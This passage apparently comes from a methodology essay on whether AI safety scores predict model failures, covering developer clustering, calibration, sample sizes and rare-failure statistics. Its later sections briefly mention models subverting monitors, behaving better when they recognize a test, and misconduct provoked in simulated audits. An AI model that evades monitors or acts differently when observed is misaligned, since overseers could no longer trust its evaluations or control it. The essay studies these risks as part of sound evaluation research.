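The study should report the improvement with a margin of error that treats each developer as a cluster. One way to calculate this margin is to repeat the analysis many times, each time drawing developers at random with replacement and including all their models. If the improvement disappears whenever a particular developer is missing, the evidence comes from that developer alone.

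The study should check calibration as well as ranking, because a correct ranking isn't enough for a decision about deployment. It should compare the forecast and observed failure rates among models and jobs with similar forecasts. Suppose the forecast failure rates for three models are 1%, 2% and 4%, and the observed rates are 5%, 10% and 20%. The ranking is perfect, but a company that relied on these forecasts would get five times as many failures as it expected.

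### How many models the study needs

Most studies of safety scores so far have too few models for this analysis. With Fisher's z, the transformation that gave the margin of error for Huang and colleagues' correlation, researchers can work out the number of independent models they need:

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + k + 3.

Here z is the transformed value of r, the true partial correlation between the score and the outcome, and k is the number of baseline variables. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a study of this size would detect the relationship four times out of five.

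If r = 0.3 and capability is the only baseline variable, z is 0.31 and N is about 86. N falls to about 30 if r = 0.5 and rises to 195 if r = 0.2. At r = 0.3, also adjusting for release date and ten developers would raise N from 86 to 96.

A partial correlation of 0.3 is modest. It means the score explains 9% of the variance that the baseline leaves unexplained. If the baseline explains 50% of the variance in failures, adding the score raises the total to 54.5%. A partial correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 62.5%. Huang and colleagues' study included 13 models, which is too few to detect either effect reliably.

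The formula assumes that models are independent, but models from the same developer are not. Suppose that, after adjusting for capability, the scores of models from the same developer correlate with each other at 0.7, and so do their outcomes. The effect on the estimate depends on the product of these two correlations, about 0.5. Ten models from each of ten developers would then provide about as much information as 18 independent models (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). A thousand models from each would raise that figure only to about 20, so testing more models from the same ten developers cannot make up for having so few developers.

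Adjusting for the developer removes much of this problem, because the analysis then compares models from the same company. But it shows only whether the score predicts which of a company's own models is riskier. A company choosing between suppliers needs to know whether the score predicts differences in risk between models from different developers. The study should report both analyses and state that the comparison between companies will be imprecise.

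Developers could also contribute pairs of models that differ only in their training. Anthropic continued training one unfinished version of Mythos 5 with more alignment exercises, and it averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. If a safety score changed along with later failures across many such pairs, that would be stronger evidence than a correlation between unrelated models, because fewer other things would differ.

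### When failures are rare

Adding more models to the study can't make up for outcomes that rarely occur. If a model has no failures in 400 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or about 0.75%. At that rate, a million similar jobs would produce about 7,500 failures. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

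Similar trials give less information than the same number of independent trials. Suppose the 400 trials consist of 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios, and a model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario. The study then effectively has only 20 trials, and the upper limit rises to 14%.

Rare failures also make it hard to compare models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 67% chance of getting through 400 independent trials without a failure, and a model with five times that failure rate has a 13% chance. Many models would have zero or one failure, so even a score that closely tracks true failure rates could correlate only weakly with the observed results.

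Researchers can make failures more common by using harder situations, such as tasks with no legitimate solution. This gives the study more statistical power, but it measures how models behave in those situations rather than in ordinary use. In Anthropic's simulations, an AI auditor tried to provoke misconduct, so the company warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. It also doesn't know how often such situations arise in real use. A study that relies on difficult scenarios should include some ordinary ones and check that models that fail more often in the difficult scenarios also tend to fail more often in the ordinary ones.

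### Reading the results

The same correlation can support very different decisions, depending on which comparisons it survives.

| Result | Most likely reading | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| The score predicts failures only without the capability baseline | It mostly repeats general capability | Use the capability index |
| The score predicts failures beyond the full baseline | It contains additional information about these outcomes | Use it to compare models in similar deployments, with its margin of error |
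| The score predicts failures within one developer only | It reflects something particular to that developer's models or training | Use it to compare that developer's models, but not to compare suppliers |
| The score predicts simulated failures but not incidents | The simulations miss important causes, or the incident data are too poor to tell | Keep supervision unchanged and improve the outcome data |

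The first result would show that the company could get the same forecast from a measure it already has. The score could still help estimate total risk, since capability is part of that risk.

Only the second result would justify using a safety score, but it wouldn't show that the score measures a single property called safety. A score could beat the baseline because it measures how readily a model refuses requests. If adding a refusal benchmark to the baseline eliminated the improvement, the score would still be useful for prediction, but calling it a safety score would be misleading.

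A study can fail to detect an improvement that exists. Suppose a study of 86 independent models, with capability as its only baseline variable, finds a partial correlation of 0.1. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.31, so the result is consistent with no improvement and with a modest one. To conclude that a score isn't worth using, researchers should decide in advance on the smallest improvement that would matter and show that the whole interval lies below it.

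The fourth result is the hardest to interpret because incident data are so sparse. If a company's records cover five models and two incidents, the lack of a correlation means almost nothing. But if they cover thousands of comparable jobs per model and dozens of incidents, the lack of a correlation would be strong evidence that the simulations don't represent real work, possibly because the models recognize them as simulations.

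### Whether the study would come too late

One objection is that the models will have changed by the time the study ends. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI models need for AI research are advancing fast and becoming harder to measure. The capability index in the baseline might therefore need new tests before the study ends.

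Assessments of single companies already lag months behind the models they cover, and a validity study that took a year would lag further. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November and covered models from July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July.

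The relationship between scores and failures could also change as models become more capable. Anthropic expects that future models may be able to subvert its monitors, behave better when they recognize a test, and eventually act in ways too sophisticated to simulate. A score that predicts failures well in one generation of models might therefore not predict them in the next.

The study would test a scoring procedure that researchers can apply to each new generation of models. They could start with dozens of existing open-weight models, scoring them and running the simulations within months. They would then publish a forecast for each new model before testing it, so evidence would accumulate with every release.

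Negative results would be useful immediately, because a company has no good reason to relax its supervision of the next model based on a score that can't beat the baseline on current ones. Positive results would be more provisional. An error as large as predicting a 27% failure rate for a model that fails 82% of the time should be enough to suspend the score's use until researchers can explain the error.

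The objection holds for the strongest models, because a score that works on weaker models might still fail on the first model able to defeat its monitors. A company could still use the score to decide which models need extra supervision. A mistake would then lead only to some unnecessary reviewing, as long as the company never removed existing supervision because of a good score.
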